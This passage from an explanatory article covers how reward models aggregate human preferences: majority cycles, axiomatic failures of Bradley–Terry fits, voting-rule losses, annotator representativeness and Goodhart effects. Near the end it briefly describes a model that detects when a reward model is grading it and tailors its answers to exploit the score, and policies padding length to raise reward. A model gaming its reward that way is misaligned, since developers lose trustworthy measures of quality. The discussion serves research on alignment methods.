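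The researchers would have to choose the responses carefully, because near-copies would produce near-ties, and responses written to differ as much as possible might produce more cycles than a model's ordinary output. Using both kinds and reporting them separately would show how much this choice affects the results. Asking some people to judge the same pair again a week later would show how much of the disagreement comes from individuals changing their minds.

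For each prompt, the researchers would then run one test that can confirm transitivity and another that can confirm a cycle, and count the prompts on which neither is conclusive. With 300 people per pair, they could easily detect the example cycle in the section on pairwise preferences, which has majorities of 64% to 69%. Detecting majorities of 52% would take many more people, since a margin of error of two percentage points requires about 2,400 per pair. The study could therefore fail to establish how common narrow cycles are, but it would show how often a large majority would prefer a different response whichever one the model gives.

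## Can a single score be made to follow the majority?

If majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair, but training may not find it. One reason is that a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count, which in the colour example put red above blue although most people preferred blue. In that example, each response's score could be set independently. A real reward model also has to score text that nobody has judged, so it calculates all its scores from the same parameters, which creates new errors.

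### How a score can rank the better answer lower

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, length and the number of useful facts. The developer fits two numbers, the points for each extra 100 words and for each extra fact. Among the annotators, 60% like longer answers, and value one more fact above another 100 words. The other 40% like facts too, but dislike length so much that two more facts don't make up for 200 more words.

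The developer collects 2,000 verdicts on pairs where one answer is 200 words longer than the other. For 1,000 of the verdicts, the longer answer also has two more facts. The longer answer wins 60% of the time with or without the extra facts, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.20 points per 100 words and nothing for facts.

The model then scores two new answers, one of which is 100 words shorter and has one more fact. Everyone prefers the shorter one, but the model scores it 0.20 lower. Correcting the order would take about 80 additional unanimous verdicts on such pairs in the training data, so 50 wouldn't be enough.

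The model has enough features to agree with the majority on all three kinds of pair. It would do so if it gave one point per 100 words and three per fact. Fitting does not produce these weights because it is designed to match the size of each split as well as its direction, and the 2,000 contested verdicts outweigh the few unanimous ones.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that such failures can happen with any standard convex loss, including the logistic loss. They study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, and test them against two requirements:

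- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences put all the responses in one order, and some choice of weights would produce that order, the fitted score must produce it.

For every such loss, there is a population for which the fitted score breaks both. In their proof, everyone ranks the same six responses, so the failure doesn't depend on uneven data as it does in the example above. Three of the responses differ clearly, and a majority ranks them in one order while everyone else ranks them in reverse. The other three are near-copies. With the logistic loss, these disagreements lead the fit to reward one feature and ignore the other. One near-copy has slightly less of the rewarded feature and slightly more of the ignored one, and everyone prefers it to its original. The difference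 is too small to influence the fit, so the score ranks the copy lower. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but that the result holds once the value is corrected.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, proves that unanimity can still fail with only three voters when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. The proofs add responses until they exhaust the model's flexibility, which takes eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind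 current reward models.

These results show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice, but argue that a method that can ignore such agreement fails a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy give unanimity a more practical meaning by treating written principles as the voters. A failure then means that one response can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

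### Near-copies can change the winner

The ranking can also depend on how many versions of each answer the developer collects. In the colour example, red has a Borda score of 0.7, blue 0.6 and green 0.2. Suppose we add three copies of red that nobody can tell from the original. Blue still gets 60% of the vote against every rival, so its score stays at 0.6. Each red now ties with the three others, so its score falls to

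$$\frac{3\times 0.5 + 0.4 + 1}{5} = 0.58.$$

Blue now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. The copies help the majority's choice here, but three copies of green would hurt it by raising red's score to 0.88. Even a trivial preference between copies can change the winner. If all five people slightly preferred the original red to its three copies, the original would also score 0.88 and beat blue.

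Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common with language models, because a model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. The number of paraphrases reflects the model that wrote them more than what people want. A developer can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025. It places the responses in a space where similar ones are close together, then imagines drawing a random point in that space and finding the nearest response. A response's uniqueness weight, $w(y)$, is the probability that it is the nearest. The method multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by both responses' weights:

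$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P_x(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) \;+\; \text{a penalty on large scores}.$$

Suppose red, blue and green each cover a third of the space, so that four copies of red share one third. Ignoring the penalty, the weighted Borda scores are 0.63 for red and 0.57 for blue, with or without the copies. In general, the method guarantees that near-copies get nearly equal scores and that adding one hardly affects the other scores. This guarantee assumes that similar responses get similar shares of the vote, and it applies when each response can have its own score. The method stabilises the Borda ranking, so in this example red, the majority's second choice, always wins.

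The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Red wins only if green carries more than a fifth of the weight, so a measure that confines green to a small enough part of the space would change the winner. With real text, "I would tell her" and "I wouldn't tell her" are close together if the measure compares words, but far apart if it compares the advice given.

### Fitting only the direction of each majority

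Most people still prefer blue to red and blue to green, however many copies of red and green are added. This suggests fitting the score to which option wins each majority vote and ignoring the margin, as majority-vote labels do. Ge and colleagues prove that this also works for linear rewards. If some choice of weights matches the whole majority order, the fitted score will too.

With the logistic loss, if some weights rank every pair correctly, multiplying them all by a large enough number brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. Any score that gets a pair wrong has a loss of at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, on that pair. Minimizing the total loss therefore produces a score that ranks every pair correctly. In the example with length and facts, training on majority labels would give the correct order for all three kinds of pair, however many verdicts the developer collected on each.

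But sometimes no choice of weights matches the majority order. For example, a linear reward with a single feature can only rank responses from the lowest value to the highest or the reverse. For three responses, that allows two of the six possible orders. When no weights match, the fitted reward must contradict at least one majority, and the majority labels don't show which majorities are narrow and which are unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that fits a linear reward using only the direction of each majority will violate unanimity for some population.

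One option is to choose, from the rankings a linear reward can produce, the one that disagrees with the fewest individual verdicts. This is the Kemeny rule restricted to those rankings. It takes the size of each majority into account, but Ge and colleagues show that it can still violate unanimity.

### A Copeland rule that respects unanimity

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. It gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score (the number of majority contests a response wins), provided that some choice of weights can rank that response first while respecting every unanimous preference. If no weights can, the rule tries the response with the next-highest score. It then fills second place in the same way, without changing first place, and continues down the list.

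This rule satisfies both requirements. It also puts a response first if more than half the population ranks it first, and a winning response stays first if someone ranks it higher than before.

The guarantees assume that a linear reward could produce each person's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues note that without this assumption, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule can't choose even the first response in the ranking. The rule also has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each response it tries in each position. For 1,000 responses, it could have to solve about 500,000 problems, although each is fairly small.

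Ge and colleagues say that developers could estimate majorities and unanimous preferences from a sample. Unanimous preferences are harder to estimate. Suppose everyone prefers the same response but each person clicks the wrong button 1% of the time. A panel of five would still record a unanimous preference 95% of the time, but a panel of 1,000 almost never would. A developer would therefore have to decide how much dissent to ignore, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and didn't test the rule on a language model.

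### Choosing better comparisons

Developers can also keep the usual loss and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if at least two people want different things and the feature differences are all the same size and spread evenly over every direction. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody has judged.

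With such even data, no feature gains influence by varying more often than the others. If everyone liked a change that lowered the score, shifting the weights towards that change would reduce the loss on every person's verdicts, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

The theorem doesn't extend to pairwise majorities, which the fitted score can still get wrong. The example with length and facts shows how a change that fixes one problem can cause the other. Suppose the developer adds verdicts on pairs of equally long answers that differ by one fact, where everyone prefers the answer with the extra fact. The table shows the resulting fit:

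| Verdicts added | Points per 100 words | Points per fact | Predicted share preferring 200 more words (true share 60%) | Predicted share preferring 100 fewer words and one more fact (true share 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 60% | 45% |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 54% | 55% |
| 1,000 | −0.13 | 0.72 | 44% | 70% |

With 300 added verdicts, the model ranks every kind of pair correctly. With 1,000, it correctly rewards extra facts but wrongly predicts that most people prefer shorter answers. It predicts that about 81% of people will prefer an answer that has two extra facts and is no longer than its rival. Only 60% chose such an answer when it was 200 words longer, and the fit narrows that gap by penalizing length. All the verdicts in the table are accurate, so checking the annotators' work wouldn't reveal the problem.

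Hollender and Kraiczy question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If 51% of people hold one set of values and 49% another, this property requires the score to follow the first group completely, and a small shift in opinion would make it switch entirely to the second. A developer might prefer a compromise.

Covering all directions evenly is also hard. The text representations that reward models use have hundreds or thousands of features, and a model's responses won't differ equally in every direction. A developer can rescale the differences to the same size, but may also need to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones to balance their directions. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how to choose those weights and how much data this would take. Their paper contains no experiments.

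### Losses modelled on other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead replace the logistic loss with smooth versions of other voting rules, so that developers can train with the usual gradient methods. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response that an annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The loss based on the Kemeny rule is

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta/\tau).$$

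As $\tau$ gets smaller, the loss on each comparison approaches 1 when the score disagrees with the annotator and 0 when it agrees, so in the limit the total loss counts disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the best-fitting score then gives the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those the model can produce. If a complete majority order exists and the model can produce it, the best-fitting score will follow it. In the colour example, it ranks blue first.

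The benefit comes from ignoring how wrong a score is, which also makes training harder. With $\tau = 0.1$, a score that puts the wrong response ahead by 1 point produces a gradient about 5,500 times weaker than a tied score does. Gradient training could therefore leave a confident mistake almost unchanged, whereas the logistic loss's gradient grows as the mistake gets larger. An and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible fit but does not show that training will reach it.

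Their loss based on the Copeland rule is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\tanh\!\Big(b\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where $b$ controls how quickly the first term levels off and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large gaps. For a single pair, they prove that the best fit gives the majority's choice the higher score. For several responses, they prove only that a related formula counts wins and losses correctly once the scores are given. This doesn't show that training produces the Copeland ranking. When $b$ is very large and the penalty negligible, this loss also just counts disagreements, so it has the same target as the Kemeny version.

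An and colleagues list both losses as satisfying unanimity. This is reasonable if every response can have its own score, but Ge and colleagues' result on the Kemeny rule shows that unanimity can fail when rewards are linear.

The experiments used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, each with its own score. The Copeland-based loss reliably found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, but it was sensitive to near-ties. The Kemeny-based loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. These tests support the theory for isolated sets of options, but they don't show whether the losses work in a reward model that has to generalise. The researchers didn't train a language model.

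### How much a linear reward has to bend

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the two requirements. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each response's score:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y)\rangle + \varepsilon_y.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ lists the response's features and $\theta$ gives their weights. An optimisation program finds the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous and majority preference in the right order by a set margin. If the majorities form a cycle, the method first drops some of the majority preferences that aren't unanimous. The program always has a solution and always puts a Condorcet winner first.

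If no correction is needed, the linear reward already satisfies the requirements. If a correction is needed, a linear reward might still get the order right, but by less than the chosen margin. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that with $d$ features, a linear reward can match any ranking of up to $d+1$ responses, unless their features line up in a special way. Conflicts become likely when the same weights have to score many more responses than that, which is normal when one reward model covers thousands of prompts.

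The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so they can't help with new text. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the required margin. The developer can then discard the corrections and use the linear part alone.

The researchers tried this on data from an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation, where groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. They used 500 questions and described each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features from a pretrained text encoder. The table gives the share of preferences that each linear reward got wrong:

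| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest total correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| With a penalty on the linear part's errors | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The new methods were also faster, taking 5 and 12 minutes compared with 50 for Bradley–Terry. This is the most realistic test of these repairs, because real people ranked text from a language model. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same preferences they had used to fit the rewards. Four statements give six pairs, so they fitted 768 weights to at most 3,000 preferences. The results show that a linear reward can match far more majorities than Bradley–Terry training achieves. Reward models are needed for new questions, though, and finding out whether the advantage holds there requires a test on questions left out of the fit.

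The researchers also studied only the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good voting properties doesn't necessarily produce a policy with those properties.

### Richer features can't remove a cycle

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue that when a linear reward lacks the features to match the majority, giving it better ones can help in one way and hurt in another. They split the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from vote shares that no single score can reproduce, even when the model can tell the responses apart.

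Suppose a majority prefers the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by 67–33. If the model's features can't distinguish the first response from the third, both must get the same score, so the model misses the preference between them. The merged pair ties with the second response, because one member beats it by 67–33 and the other loses by the same margin. No cycle remains after the merge, so all the error is embedding loss. Features that separate all three responses eliminate the embedding loss, but the best fit still gives all three the same score because their preferences form a cycle. The total error is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases.

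In this example, better features only change the explanation for the error. Dong and colleagues prove that as features become more detailed, a lower limit on the embedding loss falls while a lower limit on the agreement cost rises. They also show that training the features and the score together isn't guaranteed to reduce either the loss or the cost.

In artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations, they report that total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This is weaker evidence against rich features than it seems. If a developer adds features and keeps the old ones, the best achievable fit can't get worse, because a sufficiently flexible score doesn't have to depend on the new ones. The rise in total error beyond that number must therefore come from limits on the scores or from how the researchers fitted them.

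A higher agreement cost also doesn't mean that the score puts more pairs in the wrong order. The cost rises whenever the sizes of the majorities depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern, even if the score orders every pair as the majority does. The sushi data may be an example, since the ten-item survey discussed earlier had no majority cycles among its 5,000 respondents, but the sizes of many majorities didn't fit the model. A developer who only wants the score to follow the majority can accept errors in those sizes, but no choice of features or loss function will make a single score follow every majority in a cycle.

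## Do annotators speak for the wider population?

A score could follow every majority among its annotators and still contradict the public, because most people never gave a verdict.

### Who supplies the comparisons

Early projects relied on small groups of annotators. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and acknowledged that they didn't represent everyone who would use the model. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, from the same year, came from 115 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons in the dataset, an average of almost 1,500 per person.

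Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documents contain even less detail about annotators, too little to compare them with any population. Developers who reuse published preferences or reward models also rely on the judgments of whichever annotators the original project recruited.

### Sampling people more widely

Researchers have built larger and more varied datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online platform for research participants. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, although some skew remained. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

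Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced, is larger and mostly not in English. They compare it with the two earlier datasets:

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
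| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment's annotators pick their favourite of four responses. Their choices show how often each response is picked, but not which of the other three a majority would prefer.

In PRISM, people in different places favoured different models. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Rankings also varied by topic, with one model doing well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly when people could ask about anything.

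Kirk and colleagues then ran simulations in which each panel chose a model for everyone by picking the one it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose poorly. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose less well for the whole sample than representative panels of 100 people drawn from all of it. Panels of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole sample than the representative panels did, but worse for people who weren't white.

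No model was the favourite of most US participants. When the most popular one appeared alongside three others, people chose it at most 45% of the time. A model chosen by 45% of people from a set of four could still be a Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat each rival in a one-on-one vote.

### Annotators can't choose a response they don't see

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Each person chose from four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The values came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One of its two main dimensions runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis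 on self-expression.

In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced responses, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This limits what annotators can express, because developers usually produce the responses for comparison by sampling a model several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses to these prompts contained at least one with traditional values, and only 30% contained at least one that emphasised security. On most prompts, even a perfectly representative panel could not have chosen a response with those values.

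Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether models could learn each set of values from preference data. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat their original versions only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn. But because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the test doesn't measure how well the trained models suit people.

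### Two groups judging the same responses

Because PRISM has one annotator per prompt, it can't show whether another group would have judged the same responses differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this with MultiPref, a dataset discussed earlier. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses.

Each group had only two people, so any disagreement left the group without a majority, and the two experts disagreed on about half the pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. Most of these differences involved a tie, but on 9.2% of the pairs the groups picked opposite winners. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels in 30.5% of 246 comparable cases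 and picked opposite winners in 8.5%.

When Jha included all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties in split groups.

Opposite winners also don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose both groups come from one population in which 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair. If we draw two teams of two people, and the members of each team agree with each other, the teams will still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. Ruling out this explanation would take larger groups, or a comparison between two teams of crowdworkers.

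Jha does offer some evidence of a consistent difference. Three language models that judged the same pairs agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These figures exclude pairs where a judge changed its answer when the responses swapped places. With those pairs included, the gap was smaller, and for two of the judges it could have been zero.

### Why a short ranking can hide the disagreement

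Jha also used the labels to rank six language models by how often each won. In both datasets, the ranking was the same whichever group supplied the labels. A win rate averages over many pairs, so when groups disagree on individual pairs, the wins a model gains on some can offset those it loses on others.

Changing the group did move the MultiPref win rates, by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. For any two models, the difference between their shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models swap places if that difference closes the gap between them. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the probability of a swap is

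$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{2.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The largest gap between neighbours was 11.1 points, far too wide for a change of annotators to close. The smallest was 0.8 points. That pair had a 38% chance of swapping, but didn't.

Jha then calculated what the same disturbance would do to a longer ranking. The calculation keeps the distance between the best and worst models fixed and spaces the others evenly between them:

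| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours, each with a 19.5% chance of swapping before rounding. The chance that at least one pair swaps is $1 - 0.805^9$, or about 0.86. This is a projection, since Jha didn't rank ten real models. The 0.86 figure also counts any change, however small. On average, fewer than two of the nine pairs would swap.

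To check the projection, Jha repeatedly resampled the MultiPref items and recalculated both rankings of the six models. The rankings differed 28% of the time, the same as the projected figure. This match gives only limited support to the projection, which assumes even gaps between models, because the real gaps were uneven. The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so applying the formula to the real gaps gives about 60%. The general conclusion that rankings change more easily when models are closely spaced is more certain than the exact probabilities.

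A reward model learns from individual verdicts, so two groups that rank chatbots identically could still train different reward models. Jha suggests this but didn't train any reward models. Some disagreements would probably cancel out here too, because a reward model learns patterns across many prompts. But if one group consistently prefers longer answers, for example, its reward model will learn that preference.

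### Where people are split

Even if the annotators are well chosen, a reward model may not predict their judgements accurately. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading reward models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses, and 25 people compared the two responses in each of ten pairs.

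The reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well both when annotators disagreed about the responses and when people rated the responses as similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models overvalue one response when people find several about equally good.

Part of this drop would occur even with a good reward model. When responses have nearly equal average ratings, small errors can change their order, which lowers the correlation. Averages are also less precise when people disagree, even with 25 ratings. The results show that a reward model is a less reliable guide to contested responses, but not that it favours one side. The study compared scores with average ratings, so it doesn't show how often the reward models contradicted a majority.

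### The same comparisons can produce different values

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and that starting model can influence the reward model's scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or fragment of text that a model processes as a unit) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

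The researchers also compared the ten reward models with votes on EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model and the users was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward model and the users put about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two reward models typically agreed on about 78%. The reward models ranked "Black people" thousands of places lower than the users did, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of training against harmful text. But the website's users weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models didn't, so these figures are weak evidence about the public.

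In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the base model by training small reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then examined how each model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". The Llama versions favoured achievement more, and the Gemma versions favoured relationships.

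With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it, and even that much data didn't close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

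These differences can't come from the annotators, because their verdicts were the same. The likely reason is that ordinary comparisons provide little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's tendencies remain. One-word answers are unlike typical chatbot responses, so the experiments don't show how much the base model would affect advice about a café. But they do show that hiring more representative annotators wouldn't be enough to make a reward model represent the public.

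### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Opinion surveys provide a more direct comparison with the public. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center. Elle turned the score for each answer $c$ to a question $q$ into a predicted share of the public:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

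With two possible answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then measured how close the predicted shares were to the actual answers of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models differed widely in how closely they matched people overall. On PRISM data, their match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the models tended to match the same groups best, and on average they were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

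A reward model can get a high figure without capturing public opinion. If the public splits 50–50 on a question, a reward model that gives both answers the same score will match it perfectly, even if the model simply can't distinguish between them. The consistent differences between groups are more informative. But all seven reward models date from 2023, and their developers didn't train them to predict survey answers.

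Surveys of finished chatbots are more recent. In July 2026, *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, almost all gave answers that were more secular and more supportive of civil rights than the average person's in most countries. Some went further in this direction than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, whose answers were much more conservative.

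*The Economist*'s comparison covers finished models, whose answers also reflect their original training text, their developers' written principles and other stages of training. Talkie's results suggest that the original text matters a great deal. The comparison therefore can't show whether annotators or reward models caused the gap between chatbots and the public.

### What reweighting can and can't fix

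Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. A developer can do the same by multiplying each annotator's term in the logistic loss by

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the population}}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the annotators}}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are under 45, compared with half the public. If 70% of the younger annotators and 20% of the older ones prefer the gentle café answer, it has the support of 60% of all annotators. Reweighting to match the public's ages multiplies each younger annotator's choice by 0.625 and each older annotator's by 2.5. Support for the gentle answer falls to 45%, and its Bradley–Terry lead changes from 0.41 to −0.20. If the annotators in each age group are typical of that group, the score now matches the public's majority preference.

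The correction makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on 20 older people. By a standard formula, the weighted sample of 100 is about as informative as an ordinary sample of 64. The problem gets worse as the developer corrects for more characteristics. Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 160 combinations, more than the number of people who annotated Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The developer can match each characteristic separately instead, but this assumes that particular combinations don't matter much.

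Reweighting also requires information about each annotator, which many datasets leave out, and it can't represent a group with no annotators. It also doesn't help if the people who take annotation work differ from others of the same age and background. Suppose older people are evenly split on the café answers, but older annotators dislike the gentle one. The public would then prefer the gentle answer by 60% to 40%, as the original sample did, and reweighting by age would turn a correct result into a wrong one.

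Weighting the verdicts can't recover preferences for responses that nobody saw, and it doesn't directly correct what a reward model inherits from its base model. The developer also has to decide which population the weights should match. India has about two-thirds of the combined population of the five Community Alignment countries, so a large enough majority there could outvote the other four countries together if every person counts equally. Counting each country equally instead would give one person in Italy more than 20 times the influence of one person in India.

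## Does optimising the score widen the gap?

A reward model can match most people's preferences on most pairs of responses and still be a poor thing to maximise. Training moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, which may be high because people like those responses or because the reward model overrates them. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

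### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If each score is a response's true appeal plus a random error, picking the highest score favours responses with lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the size of the effect. If appeal and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then

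$$\mathbb{E}[\text{appeal} \mid \text{score}=s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{appeal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{appeal})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})},$$

where $\mu$ is the average appeal. If the error has a third as much variance as the appeal, a response that scores 4 points above average is really about 3 points better. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better response on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this seemingly the easiest form to beat, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

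Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation produces responses unlike the ones used to fit the score. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually found the longer one better. A reward model fitted to those comparisons may score longer answers higher at any length, and training may then produce 2,000-word answers that people find too long. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

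Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may score longer answers higher even if readers care only about the information. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more useful. This is called causal Goodhart, in which changing a measure doesn't change the quality it was correlated with.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the score. Organised voters could favour one company's chatbot on a public voting site, or a model that can detect when a reward model is grading it could tailor its answers to that reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could do so.

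### Errors that more data can't shrink

All four mechanisms can operate even if everyone agrees which response is best. When people disagree, combining their preferences can add another error. It helps to separate two parts of the gap between a score and the majority:

- **Estimation error** is the difference between the fitted score and the score that unlimited comparisons from the same people would produce. More data shrinks it.
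- **Aggregation error** is the difference that would remain with unlimited data, because the fitting method combines people's preferences in a way that departs from majority rule.

The colour example isolates the aggregation error, because the fit uses exact vote shares. Blue is the majority's choice, but the fitted scores are 0.62 for red, 0.31 for blue and −0.93 for green. Suppose the base policy names each colour a third of the time, and training reaches the ideal policy for each optimisation strength:

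| Optimisation strength (β) | Red | Blue | Green | Average score | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0.31 | 56.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.52 | 61.2% |
| 10 | 95% | 4.5% | 0% | 0.60 | 63.0% |

At first, training mostly takes probability away from green, and both red and blue gain. Blue's share peaks at about 38% near β = 0.9. After that, green has less probability left to lose, and red's gains come increasingly from blue. By about β = 2.2, blue's share is back where it started, and it keeps falling.

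A developer would see steady improvement both in the average score and in a common test that asks people to compare the trained policy with the base policy. Red does better than blue in that test because the base policy often outputs green, and everyone prefers red to green.

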